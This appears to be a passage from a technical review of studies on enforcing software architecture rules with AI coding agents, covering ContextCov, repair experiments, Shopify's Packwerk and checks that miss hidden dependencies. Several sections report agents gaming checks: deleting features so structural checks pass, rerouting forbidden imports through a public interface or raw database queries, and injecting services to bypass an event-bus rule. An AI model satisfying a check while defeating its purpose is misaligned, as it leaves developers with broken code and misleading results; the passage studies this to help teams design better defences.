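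The effect of written advice may also depend on the program. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same 60 changes to two versions of a web application, with ten runs for each type of instruction. One version uses the Spring framework, where a new business rule normally adds a few lines to an existing function. The other uses OfficeFloor, where each rule becomes a separate function and a configuration file connects the functions.

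The instructions ranged from the bare change request to the exact formula used to score the structure. On 11 measures of how complexity was distributed, their effect on the Spring version was 2.7 to 10 times as large as on the OfficeFloor version. Total complexity stayed similar in both. OfficeFloor's design already determines where a new rule goes, which leaves less for a prompt to influence. A second agent that reviewed each change did affect the OfficeFloor version, but it concentrated the complexity in fewer places.

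Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, but the study's results don't show that OfficeFloor's structure is better. The more concentrated code did better on all the study's measures of comprehension, cost and time.

In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam compared 74 real Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that apparently had not. They counted architectural smells, warning signs such as dependency cycles. Over the six months after adoption, the number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, well within chance), while the amount of code grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison group.

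As a result, the number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, even though the code had not improved. For example, a program with 300 smells in 100,000 lines has 3 per thousand. Adding 12,800 lines with no new smells lowers the figure to 2.7 without fixing any of the original 300. The gap was still growing after six months, so it is too early to say whether smells will eventually increase along with the code.

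An earlier study of 806 projects that adopted Cursor found 30% more warnings from code analysis tools and 41% more complexity. Those figures mostly describe code inside functions, while the smells in Larsen and Moghaddam's study concern connections between packages, so the two results don't conflict. Larsen and Moghaddam's study can't isolate the effect of written rules. They often identified adoption by the appearance of a context file, so the agents and the file arrived together.

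### Why the findings seem to conflict

Taken at face value, these studies suggest that context files don't help, that a written architecture raises quality by three points out of ten, and that structural requirements cost 30 points. All three can be true because the studies measure different outcomes. The forbidden import of the shop's invoice table would affect only some of them:

| Study | Main outcome | Would the forbidden import affect it? |
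|---|---|---|
| Ghimire and Damian | imports that break a project's written rule | yes, if someone commits it |
| Canedo | judged quality, and rule violations found by a program | yes, if the description forbids it |
| Dente and colleagues | assertions passed, or zero after a structural violation | no, because it doesn't run from a lower layer to a higher one |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | tasks whose tests pass | no |
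| Orlanski and colleagues | complexity in large functions, and redundant code | hardly, because it adds only one line |
| *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* | cycles and other smells | no, because orders may already depend on billing |

Only two studies, by Ghimire and Damian and Canedo, came close to measuring whether agents obey a written import rule. We can't tell from the first how often an agent had a reason to break a rule, and the second ran only three trials for each combination of model and format. Both also tested some models that newer ones have since surpassed.

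A team can get a more relevant answer by testing its own agent. The shop's team could request the unpaid-invoices feature 20 times with the rule in the context file and 20 times without it, each from a fresh copy of the code, and count the forbidden imports with `lint-imports`. The team would need to hide the check's output from the agent during these runs, because otherwise the test would also measure the effect of enforcement. By changing the three older files to use billing's public interface and repeating the runs, the team could also see whether those files had been leading the agent to break the rule.

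## Does automatic enforcement reduce violations, and what does it cost?

Automatic enforcement usually reduces violations of the rules it covers, as long as someone has to act on the results. In human teams, checks that only report violations have often had little effect. Enforcement also takes money, time and maintenance, and people and agents sometimes satisfy a check in ways that make the code worse.

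### From a context file to executable checks

ContextCov, the system by Sharma mentioned earlier, turns the sentences of a context file into programs that check an agent's work. It first splits the file along its headings. A line such as "Use pytest" may apply only to the backend if it's under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", so a language model rewrites each line as a full sentence that includes this context. The model then sorts the sentences into four groups:

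| Kind of rule | Example | How ContextCov checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | never run `npm run compile` | a wrapper program intercepts the command and can refuse to run it |
| Source code | prefer `async`/`await` to `then` calls | a search of the syntax tree |
| Architecture, checkable by a program | the user interface must not import from the database layer | a search of the dependency graph |
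| Architecture, a matter of judgement | don't use another component's storage keys | an LLM judge, which can only warn |

For the first three groups, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 writes a short Python function, tries it on samples and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. Developers can read and edit the functions before using them. If part of the context file changes, ContextCov regenerates only the checks for that part.

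In the shop, the sentence "Only billing may import `billing/_tables.py`" would become a function that returns every import of that file from outside billing. The function would do the same job as the team's Import Linter contract, but a model would have written it, so somebody should check it against the original sentence.

ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. "Use pnpm", for example, blocks the package managers npm, yarn and bun everywhere, even if the team meant it for only one folder. Sharma prefers false alarms to missed violations, because a developer can correct a false alarm by making the instructions more precise.

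### Fewer violations in 300 bug fixes

Sharma tested ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. An agent solves a task if the project's tests pass after its fix. GPT-5.2 attempted every task in three conditions. In the first, it had only the context file. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised each patch and GPT-5.2 could revise it. In the third, the feedback came from ContextCov's checks. Both kinds of feedback ran for at most five rounds.

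| | Written rules only | LLM criticism | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches free of violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Violations per patch | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Tasks solved without a violation | 36.7% | 28.3% | 52.0% |
| Average rounds of feedback | none | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The violations that remained with ContextCov all concerned source code conventions, not processes or architecture. But Sharma doesn't say how many architectural violations the agent committed without ContextCov, so there may have been few to prevent.

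The 50.3% for LLM criticism may be wrong. The paper reports 151 clean patches and 1.01 violations per patch both when the executable checks assess these patches and when the critic does. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. The comparison with written rules alone doesn't depend on this number.

With ContextCov, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed with written rules alone, and failed 9 that it had solved with them. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.031), but Sharma made three such comparisons without correcting for their number, and a standard correction would require p below about 0.017. The result is decent evidence that the checks didn't hinder bug fixing, but weak evidence that they helped.

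### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

The same checks gave the agent feedback and scored its compliance, so an agent that revised its patch until they passed would score well. If a check encoded a rule incorrectly, a patch could pass it and still break the rule the developers meant. When Opus 4.5 reviewed the final patches, it found 30.1% of ContextCov's free of problems, compared with 29.2% of those written without feedback. Sharma concludes that Opus's objections were about other matters. That may be right, but the improvement in compliance still has no independent confirmation.

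The context files were also artificial. Most of the bug reports are older than coding agents, so Sharma had a model write a file for each project from its contributor guide, linter settings and CI configuration. Rules from these sources are probably easier to turn into checks than those developers write for agents. As the previous section described, about half of the dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found in real context files were too vague to check.

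The agent with written rules had no extra rounds to improve its patch. But extra rounds alone probably don't explain the results, since the agent with LLM criticism used more rounds than the one with ContextCov and solved fewer tasks.

The tasks also rarely involved module boundaries. *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical SWE-bench solution at about 32 lines of code. A fix that small seldom gives an agent a reason to import anything from another module, whereas the shop's unpaid-invoices feature does.

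### Repairs after a reported violation

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests for ten open-source projects. Some broke a layering rule or left out a required test, and others broke a project convention, such as a ban on console output in service code. Claude Code tried to repair each pull request five times with each of three models. It either reviewed the change on its own or received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker made by Wynter's company. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. A separate program scored the results.

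In the table, a repair is successful if the defect is gone, the code compiles and the feature is still there. "Feature removed" means the agent removed the defect but deleted or emptied a file that the pull request had added, or undid a rename that was the purpose of the change.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful repairs, alone | 26% | 46% | 45% |
| Successful repairs, with findings | 69% | 90% | 93% |
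| Feature removed, alone | 13 of 125 runs | 31 | 44 |
| Feature removed, with findings | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature removed, with findings but no deletion check | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| Average cost per change, alone | $0.18 | $0.06 | $0.91 |
| Average cost per change, with findings | $0.42 | $0.17 | $1.73 |

The findings helped most where the code didn't reveal the rule. Working alone, the models repaired nearly all defects that were visible in the code, such as calls to a function that no longer existed under that name. On pull requests that broke an architecture rule, they succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. With findings, they succeeded in 35 to 45. (These counts don't take into account whether the code compiled.)

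The comparison was uneven because the agent with findings knew where the problem was and could make a second attempt, while the agent alone had to discover both the rule and the violation. Only four of the ten projects had a context file, so in many cases the rule may not have been written anywhere the agent would look. The experiment shows that a precise report helps an agent repair a violation, but not how much better a check works than the same rule in writing. Sharma's experiment makes that comparison.

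The checker also helped agents leave correct code alone. Wynter included five correct pull requests, and agents that reviewed them without the checker usually changed the code. The checker had no actionable findings on these pull requests, and the agents that relied on it did not change the code.

A team that judges an agent only by whether a structural check passes can miss deleted features. Suppose the shop's agent puts the unpaid-invoices feature in a new file, `orders/unpaid.py`, with the forbidden import at the top. If the agent then deletes the file, `lint-imports` passes, but customers no longer see their unpaid invoices. Enforcement didn't cause this behaviour, since Fable 5.1 removed features most often when it worked alone. But a structural check can pass after either a deletion or a real repair, so the team also needs the functional test for the order page. Wynter's agents couldn't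 run tests or compile code, which may have made deletions more common than they would be in normal work.

### Checks for connections that must exist

CodeSpec (Wang et al., July 2026) checks that the parts of a new feature are connected, whereas most of the architectural checks described so far forbid connections.

The agent first divides a feature into smaller requirements. For each one, it lists the functions or classes involved and arranges them in a chain. Every link needs two justifications, one from the requirement and one from existing code. A model then translates the chain into two kinds of checks. For the unpaid-invoices feature, the architecture checks might be:

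1. `billing/api.py` contains a function `unpaid_invoices`.
2. `orders/summary.py` calls this function.
3. The function's result reaches the summary that the order page displays.

The behaviour checks run the program and examine outputs, boundary cases and state changes. They might test that the page omits paid invoices, that an order with no invoices causes no error, and that an invoice disappears from the list once the customer pays it. The agent keeps editing until all checks pass or it reaches its interaction limit.

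The agent's original solution, which reads billing's table directly, would fail the first two architecture checks. But if the agent added and called the function but left its old import of `_tables` in place, all three checks would pass. The shop would therefore still need its import rule, although that rule can't detect that half of the feature is missing.

Wang and colleagues tested CodeSpec on FeatureBench, whose tasks require about 800 lines of code each. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CodeSpec passed an average of 49.9% of each task's tests on the full set of 200 tasks. Claude Code passed 41.1% with the same model, and RTADev, an agent that plans the architecture in ordinary text, passed 46.1%. CodeSpec completely solved 28 of the 200 tasks, compared with 26 for RTADev. On a subset of 100 tasks, it solved 17, fewer than the 24 solved by the much simpler Mini-SWE-Agent, although Wang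 and colleagues write that CodeSpec solved the most.

To separate the effects of the two kinds of checks, the researchers removed them in turn on a set of 30 tasks:

| Version | Tests passed | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of checks | 70.7% | 9 | $0.18 |
| No architecture checks | 66.6% | 7 | $0.16 |
| No behaviour checks | 64.0% | 6 | $0.13 |
| Neither | 62.6% | 7 | $0.09 |

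The architecture checks seem to add 4.1 percentage points. However, each of these averages has a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points, so 30 tasks are too few to establish that the checks help at all. The study also didn't count forbidden dependencies. At most, it suggests that checking a feature's structure can help an agent finish the feature, which is a different benefit from keeping modules separate.

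### What human teams did with violations

Studies of enforcement in human teams are older, but some followed real programs for months. They differ mainly in whether developers could ignore the results.

*Constructive architecture compliance checking* (Knodel, Muthig and Rost, 2008) reports an experiment in which six teams each developed a software component. Three teams received an immediate warning whenever a change broke the intended structure, and they introduced about 60% fewer structural violations than the other three. The sample was small, and a later review notes that the developers were master's students, but few such studies have a comparison group. Knodel and colleagues attribute part of the effect to developers learning about the architecture from the warnings. An agent that starts every session without memory would lose that part of the benefit unless it saved what it learned.

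Late reports had much less effect in *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, a 2015 study by Buckley, Ali and colleagues. The participants were experienced developers, most of them software architects, who were responsible for five systems at four financial companies, ranging from 38,000 to 2.2 million lines of code. In a session of one to two hours, each participant drew the intended architecture and used a tool to compare it with the code. Four to seven months later, no participant had removed more than half of the violations, two had removed none, and nobody planned to deal with those that remained.

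Only one participant had changed any code. Others had corrected the assignment of files to modules or changed the drawing to match the code. In one company, the developers refused to stop bypassing certain interfaces, arguing that using them would slow the system too much, and the architect accepted this. Participants also said that they lacked staff for the work, that new features had priority, and that the violations were too deeply embedded. In an earlier IBM study cited by Buckley and colleagues, researchers reported violations every four to five months for two years, but the reports did not lead the team to remove any.

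Merson (2013), in *Ultimate Architecture Enforcement*, moved architecture checks to commit time because developers may ignore reports. In *Introducing an Architectural Conformance Process in Continuous Integration* (2017), Pinto, Terra and colleagues studied a check that blocks the merge. Three developers were moving a Java web application to a new codebase, and they gradually introduced 44 rules over eleven weeks and six releases. The check found 42 violations. The team resolved all of them by the next release, usually on the same day. The last release added 15 rules and had no violations.

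This is a much better record than the financial companies had, but the projects differed in more ways than blocking. Pinto's team had a small program of at most 13,732 lines, and no release produced more than 13 violations. One developer wrote the rules and made all the corrections. There was also no similar team without the check to compare against.

Some of the reasons people gave for leaving violations in place may matter less when agents do the repairs. Staff time is less of an obstacle if an agent can repair a violation for less than two dollars, as in Wynter's experiment, though those violations were in new code and not deeply embedded in a system. But cheap repairs don't help if the intended architecture is wrong or makes the program too slow.

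### Shopify's experience with Packwerk

The most detailed account of what enforcement costs in a large program comes from the e-commerce company Shopify, whose main program had over 2.8 million lines of Ruby code when the company described it. In 2020, Shopify released Packwerk, a free tool that checks dependencies between "packages" in Ruby programs. Packwerk records existing violations in a todo file as a baseline. Shopify was unusually frank about the results in *A Packwerk Retrospective* (2024).

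Shopify had divided its program by areas of commerce, such as delivery and checkouts. Packwerk produced enormous todo files, which list violations, for every area. The files grew with each new feature, so developers could evidently add new violations easily.

The problem was often how the code was divided into packages. For instance, a class called "shop billing settings" had been put in the billing package because of its name, but it also recorded whether a shop was fraudulent. The program had to check for fraud on every request, so many other packages needed the class. The team eventually moved it to the lowest layer, where any code could use it. Redirecting each of those uses through an approved interface would have passed the tool's checks but left the class in the wrong place.

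Packwerk also had privacy checks, which allowed other packages to use only code in a special public folder. At Shopify, developers put a large amount of poorly documented code in that folder, even though it was never meant to be public. The checks also drew attention away from whether one package should depend on another. Shopify removed them in Packwerk 3.0.

The team then spent many months creating one package with no violations and no dependencies, containing the most basic code in the program. When it resolved the last violation, it discovered that Packwerk didn't clean up the todo file of a finished package. Nobody had noticed this bug in the years since the release, so Shopify's team was probably the first to finish such a list. Even then, the package wouldn't start by itself, because some of its dependencies were in places that Packwerk doesn't examine. To keep the package independent,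 the team added a CI step that runs the package's tests without the rest of the program.

Shopify has discussed removing Packwerk from its main program but still credits it with keeping new dependencies out of the lowest layer, whose position everyone could agree on. The closest equivalent in the shop is the rule that db may not use any other module. Whether web may call billing directly is more a matter of opinion, and a team should expect to revise that rule.

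### False alarms and rule upkeep

ContextCov's checks reported 5,435 possible violations in the existing code of the 12 test projects. Human reviewers judged 82.8% of a random sample of 384 to be correct, so about one report in six was a false alarm. This figure covers all kinds of rules, not just architectural ones, and comes from existing code, where unusual exceptions may be more common than in an agent's new patch.

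A false alarm can do more harm with an agent than with a person. A developer who knows the project may dismiss it in seconds, but an agent may rewrite correct code until the alarm disappears, especially if it has been told not to finish while a check fails.

Hand-written rules can also be wrong. Pinto's team wrote a rule that service classes could depend only on controllers, the classes that handle requests. The developer had forgotten to allow Java's standard library, so the rule would have banned almost any useful code, and the team dropped it after the first check. At the end of the study, the developer and the researchers reviewed all 44 rules and condensed them to 14. They merged many, made some stricter and removed four that were unrelated to the architecture, including one about which classes could use Java's list type. Some of the original rules had been too weak because they covered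 only declarations and not other uses of a class.

Teams can't avoid this work by installing a standard tool. Wynter ran nine free analysis tools with default settings on the 31 planted defects, and together they found 8. A general linter has no rules about which modules a particular team wants to keep apart. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 395 developers in which teams seldom checked their code against the intended architecture, and automated such checks even less often.

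Leaving violations in place can also create a lot of work later. Pinto and colleagues cite a large banking application whose original architecture would have taken an estimated 2,100 person-days to restore. None of these studies recorded how many hours a team spent writing and maintaining rules, so nobody can compare that effort with the effort of repair.

### Run time and model costs

ContextCov's feedback took 27.7 seconds per task on average, compared with 133.7 seconds for the LLM critic. The median time for a whole task rose 30%, from 185 seconds with only written rules to 240 seconds with ContextCov.

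Sharma measured the overhead of feedback by the amount of text sent to a language model. ContextCov sent about 6,300 characters per task and the critic about 19,500. Per solved task, the critic sent 3.4 times as much text as ContextCov. This comparison doesn't include Claude Code's one-time generation of the 788 checks or the agent's work revising its patches.

In Wynter's experiment, the findings roughly doubled or tripled the cost per change. The cost per successful repair changed less because more repairs succeeded. It fell from about $0.70 to $0.61 with Haiku 4.5 and from $2.03 to $1.86 with Fable 5.1, but rose from about $0.13 to $0.19 with Sonnet 5.5. These amounts include the checker's usage fees but not its licence. Sonnet with findings succeeded twice as often as Fable without them, at about a fifth of the cost per change. A team that uses an expensive model mainly because it makes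 fewer mistakes of this kind may get better value from a cheaper model with a checker.

An ordinary import check should cost less than either of these systems because it doesn't call a language model. The main expense is the agent's work on the violations the check reports.

### Code that satisfies the check but not its purpose

Suppose the shop's agent has to get rid of its forbidden import of the invoice table. It could add one line to billing's public interface and change one in orders:

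```python
# billing/api.py
from shop.billing._tables import invoices

# orders/summary.py
from shop.billing.api import invoices
```

`lint-imports` now passes, because only billing imports `_tables.py` directly. But orders still uses the table itself. The agent has made the table public, much as Shopify's developers did with their private code. The team could forbid `api.py` from exposing tables, or have someone review every addition to the public interface. The `CODEOWNERS` file described earlier would send this change to the billing team.

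Excessive indirection is harder to prohibit. Shopify's team removed many forbidden references by having high-level code pass objects down to low-level code, so the low-level code no longer needed to name them. This is a respectable technique, but the team found that it often made the code harder to understand. For example, the shop's billing module could receive a function that looks up a delivery address instead of importing the orders module. This would remove the cycle between the two modules from the import graph, but a reader of billing would have to search elsewhere to learn where addresses come from.

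A structural requirement can also make a program less likely to work, as the experiments by Dente and colleagues in the previous section showed. A team therefore needs to expect some later benefit to justify adding a boundary, such as being able to replace the invoice table without changing other modules.

### The missing comparison

No study has yet measured that later benefit for coding agents. Sharma and Wynter gave their agents a fresh copy of the code for every task, so a violation in one task could not make the next one harder. Orlanski and colleagues had agents extend their own code over many steps, but without enforced boundaries. OpenAI's team worked for months with enforced boundaries, but had no comparison team working without them. *ArchGuard-APR* (Feiz Deilami, 2026) compared program repair with and without architectural constraints, but the pilot had only two usable pairs of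 tasks and no successful repair in either condition.

A proper test would follow one codebase over a long period, with and without enforcement. A researcher could make two copies of the shop program and have the same agent make the same 200 changes to each. The agent would read the same context file in both copies, but only one copy would have to pass `lint-imports` before each merge. The researcher would need to repeat the sequence several times, because one early design decision can affect every later change.

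The experiment would need to measure how well the agent makes a final set of changes that the boundaries should make easier, such as the switch to payment in instalments. If enforcement is worthwhile, the agent should complete these changes with fewer edits, lower costs and fewer new bugs in the copy with enforced boundaries. A final count of forbidden imports wouldn't be enough, since that copy would have few by design.

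## Which dependencies and functional bugs do structural checks miss?

Structural checks miss dependencies that don't appear in the dependency graph, design violations that don't involve a forbidden import, and errors in what the program computes. Stricter import rules don't help with any of these, because the graph doesn't contain the information needed to detect them.

### Connections without an import

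Suppose `lint-imports` has rejected the import of billing's invoice table, and the shop's agent rewrites `orders/summary.py` like this:

```python
from shop.db import connection

def unpaid_invoices(order_id):
    return connection.query(
        "SELECT id, amount FROM invoices WHERE order_id = ? AND paid = 0",
        order_id,
    )
```

This is the workaround mentioned earlier, a query through db. The check passes because orders is allowed to use db and the table's name appears only inside a string, which an import checker ignores. The file still depends on the `paid` column, but the dependency graph no longer shows that a change to `_tables.py` can affect it.

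Programs can make several other kinds of connection without an import:

| Connection | What the two sides share | A change that breaks it | A check that can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared database table | table and column names in a query | a renamed column | database permissions |
| Dynamic loading | a module name that the program looks up while it runs | a renamed module | runtime tracing |
| Injected object | an object that a third file passes in | a renamed function | runtime tracing |
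| Event | the event's name and data | a renamed field | contract test |
| Network call | an address and a response format | a different response | contract test |

In Python, `importlib.import_module(name)` loads whichever module the variable `name` holds. If that value comes from a settings file, no tool can resolve the dependency from the code alone. Java programs can do something similar by using reflection to look up classes and methods by name. GraalVM can compile Java programs into standalone executables, but it must identify in advance which classes a program will look up this way. Documentation for an older version describes a partial solution in which the compiler tries to work out the targets of reflection calls and developers list the remaining ones by hand. A team could do the same for a structural check and reject any dynamic loading that isn't on the list.

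Missing edges can also mislead tools that look for unused code. *Known Limitations (Caveats)*, from the documentation of a small plug-in that finds unused Java libraries, warns that the plug-in can't detect classes loaded by name, so it may report an essential library as unused. Frameworks that generate code while the program runs, such as Spring and Hibernate, cause similar problems. An agent that deletes every library reported as unused could break the program.

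Injection means that a piece of code receives an object as an argument instead of importing it. In the task-management programs that agents built for Canedo, services were allowed to communicate only through an event bus. Some agents got around this rule by injecting one service into another through the constructor, the function that creates the receiving service. The receiving service could then call the other directly, although its file contained no forbidden import.

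Teams often use events to avoid direct dependencies between modules. Suppose the orders module publishes an `order_cancelled` event through a shared message system, and billing responds by issuing a refund. Neither module imports the other, so structural checks pass. But billing depends on the data in the event. If an agent working in orders renames the event's `order_id` field, customers stop getting refunds.

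### Ordinary dependencies that tools overlook

Checkers also miss some dependencies that are plainly visible in the code. *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues, 2017) compared ten tools on a purpose-written Java program containing 34 types of dependency, taken from an inventory of the ways object-oriented code can refer to other code. The tools reported 77% of the program's dependencies on average, with large differences between them. In one module of FreeMind, an open-source mind-mapping program, they reported 72%.

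Every tool could be improved, and ten of the 34 dependency types were especially hard to detect. Pruijt and colleagues counted how often those ten occur in five open-source systems and concluded that failing to detect them matters in practice.

A tool that misses 23% of dependencies doesn't necessarily miss 23% of violations. If a file uses a forbidden module in six places and the tool reports only one of them, the check still fails. A missed dependency hides a violation only when it is the only dependency between two files that a rule keeps apart. Some tools have probably improved since 2017, but Ghimire and Damian acknowledge that the import checker they used on rules from context files has the same problem.

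ArchUnit can miss dependencies on constants. When a Java class uses a constant from another class, such as a fixed tax rate, the compiler normally copies the value into the class that uses it. ArchUnit reads the compiler's output, which no longer contains the reference. A user named Giorgio reported in the project's discussion forum that a rule banning one package from depending on another found no violation when the only dependency was on a constant. ArchUnitNET, the counterpart for C#, lists constant fields among its limitations.

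Such a dependency can cause errors. In a Java version of the shop, if the team changed the tax rate in billing and recompiled only that module, orders would keep using the old rate. A checker that reads source code instead of compiled code could find the reference.

### How to find or block hidden connections

The shop's team can catch the agent's query with a second structural test, which searches the strings in the code for the table's name:

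```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

def test_only_billing_queries_the_invoice_table():
    found = []
    for file in Path("shop").rglob("*.py"):
        if "billing" in file.parts:
            continue
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(file.read_text())):
            if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and isinstance(node.value, str):
                if "from invoices" in node.value.lower():
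                    found.append(f"{file}:{node.lineno}")
    assert not found, found
```

This test reports the agent's query with its file and line number. It would miss a query that reaches the table through `JOIN invoices`, or one that builds the table's name from parts. It may still be enough for an agent that just took the quickest way to get a page working.

Database permissions are harder to get around. In a database such as PostgreSQL, each module can have its own account:

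```sql
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON orders, deliveries TO orders_user;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON invoices TO billing_user;
```

The first account has no permission to read invoices, so the agent's query fails however the agent writes it. The functional test for the order page then fails too, and the agent gets the error while still working on the task.

The shop would have to change its db module first, because all modules currently share one connection. Even then, code in orders could obtain billing's connection, because both modules run inside the same program. Permissions give much firmer protection when modules run as separate programs with separate passwords.

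Runtime tracing records what the program does while it runs. The db module could log which file requested each query and which table the query used, and a test could compare the log with the team's rules:

```
orders/summary.py      orders      allowed
orders/summary.py      invoices    violation
billing/_tables.py     invoices    allowed
```

A trace can also show which modules the program loads by name and which injected objects it calls. But it covers only code that runs, so if the agent's query is in a branch that no test reaches, the query won't appear in the log. An import check covers every file, whether or not a test runs it, so tracing can supplement the import check but not replace it.

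When modules communicate through events or network calls, the team usually wants to keep the connection working. It can write a contract test, which records what one side needs from the other. For example, the billing team might require every `order_cancelled` event to contain an `order_id`, and the project could run this test whenever someone changes the orders module. If an agent renames the field, the test fails, even though no import connects the two modules.

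### Breaking a design without breaking an import rule

Code can also depart from a design in ways that have little to do with hidden dependencies. In Canedo's experiment, an import checker and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both assessed each of the 90 programs. In 11 programs, the checker found no violations, but the judge scored compliance with the rules at 5 out of 10 or lower.

Canedo attributes the low scores to problems that import analysis can't detect. Some programs injected services into each other. In others, the router, which receives outside requests, coordinated work between services that should have communicated through the event bus.

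However, the judge wasn't always right. It gave one program full marks for compliance even though the checker had found a forbidden import between two services. That program's overall score of 9.50 tied for the highest among the programs Sonnet 4.6 wrote. The complaint about routers is also debatable. In some of the best programs, the router supplied information that one service lacked, which Canedo describes as a clean solution, so some of the 11 low scores may reflect an ambiguous rule rather than a clear breach.

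Across all 90 programs, Sonnet's compliance scores correlated only weakly with the number of import violations (r = −0.33, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation). Scores from GPT-5, the second judge, correlated with Sonnet's less on compliance than on any other quality (r = 0.37), whereas an import check at least gives the same result every time it runs on the same code.

A program can also pass an import check because its parts depend on shared data rather than on imports. The checker found no violations in the three programs that Sonnet 4.6 built without architectural guidance, although the judge gave them an average of only 3.00 for compliance. These programs kept their data in a shared store, so their code could probably access all of it without importing another service.

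Canedo also calculated a broader automated score, which covers components, web routes, communication patterns and other architectural features. The three programs averaged 96.8%. Communication patterns account for 20 of the 100 points, so the programs must have earned most of those points even though none had an event bus. All three would have failed a structural test that required an event bus and services that use it.

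### Can language models find violated design decisions?

Many design decisions are hard to express as import rules. Teams often write them down in architecture decision records, short documents that explain a decision, its context and its consequences. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can detect code that violates these decisions.

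The study extracted 1,317 decisions, which it treated as accepted, from 980 records in 109 open-source projects. For each decision, a search program selected the most similar pieces of code, five by default. The model Marco-o1 then classified the code as complying, not complying, or insufficient to settle the question. Three other models checked its answer.

People reviewed a sample of 305 decisions. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 65 of these were violations, and that the models did as follows:

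| Model | Correct answers | Violations found, out of 65 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 91.1% | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.4% | 60 | 10 |
| Mistral NeMo | 85.2% | 50 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 55 | 8 |

Marco-o1 correctly classified every decision that the code followed. But of the 61 decisions that can't be checked from code, such as those about cost or team organisation, it wrongly classified 15 as compliant.

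All four models are small, with 8 to 15 billion parameters, and date from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably do better. But the test was easier than checking a whole program. The human reviewers saw only the same pieces of code as the models, so the models wouldn't have been marked down for missing a violation elsewhere in the program. The models were also instructed to report a violation if the selected code showed no trace of the decision, although the search might have missed the relevant file.

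Fleiss' kappa for the models, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.72. This is less impressive than it looks because the three checking models saw Marco-o1's answer before giving their own. Su and colleagues also counted decisions with labels such as "proposed" or "work in progress" as accepted, so some violations may concern plans a team had not yet carried out.

The researchers examined 92 of the 305 cases in which models made mistakes. Infrastructure and deployment accounted for 39 of them, and broad principles for 24. Another 16 concerned interactions between modules or services, where the models struggled to follow a process through several components. The most common cause of error was misreading the decision itself, for example by treating partial compliance as full compliance.

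Su and colleagues conclude that models can assist with such reviews but can't replace people. For the shop, that would mean a model could flag possible breaches for a person to examine, but only the import check would block a merge.

### What reviewers object to in patches that pass

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* found almost no link between passing tests and respecting design constraints. Language models extracted the constraints from human reviewers' discussions in pull requests, and annotators kept 1,787 that applied to 495 issues in six projects. The resulting benchmark, SWE-Shield, includes constraints on error handling, consistency between interfaces and reuse of existing code, most of which a dependency graph doesn't show.

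A database query in the web framework Django returned duplicate results, and a developer fixed this by adding a call to `distinct()`. The project accepted the fix because it passed the tests, then withdrew it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one that uses `Exists()`. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro attempted the same issue using `distinct()` and passed every test.

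In another Django issue, the reviewers wanted a file-locking function to handle only `BlockingIOError`, the error that occurs when a file is already locked. The agents' patches caught every `OSError`, which includes unrelated failures. Neither mistake crosses a module boundary.

The benchmark has a set of small changes, with an average of 13 lines, and a set of larger ones that average 198 lines. These are four of the seven combinations of agent and model tested:

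| Model and agent | Size of changes | Passed the tests | Satisfied all applicable constraints | Violated at least one | Passed and satisfied all applicable constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent | large | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonar Foundation Agent | small | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Live-SWE-agent | small | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 34.6% |
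| Kimi-K2, Lingxi | small | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 25.6% |

On the small changes, only 36% to 45% of the patches that passed the tests also satisfied every applicable constraint. The rest include patches to which no constraint applied, so not all of them broke one.

The researchers then gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 39.9% to 35.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fewer patches passed the tests after the revision, except with GPT-5. In one case, an agent was told to reuse an existing implementation but still wrote its own version for some situations.

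Three language models decided by majority vote whether a patch satisfied each constraint. Their verdicts matched those of human experts in 80.8% of a sample, so differences of a few percentage points between agents may not mean much. All of the models are also at least a generation old.

Human review remains the main way to find such problems, but a team can automate a check when reviewers keep making the same comment. For instance, a linter rule could forbid `except OSError` in locking code. The `distinct()` mistake needs a functional test that runs on PostgreSQL, because the reviewers objected that the program could return wrong results.

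### Two programs with the same graph

Suppose billing's public interface gets a function `invoices(order_id)`, which returns each invoice with its amount and status. An agent uses it to show how much a customer still owes:

```python
# orders/summary.py
from shop.billing import api

def amount_due(order_id):
    return sum(i.amount for i in api.invoices(order_id)
               if i.status != "paid")
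```

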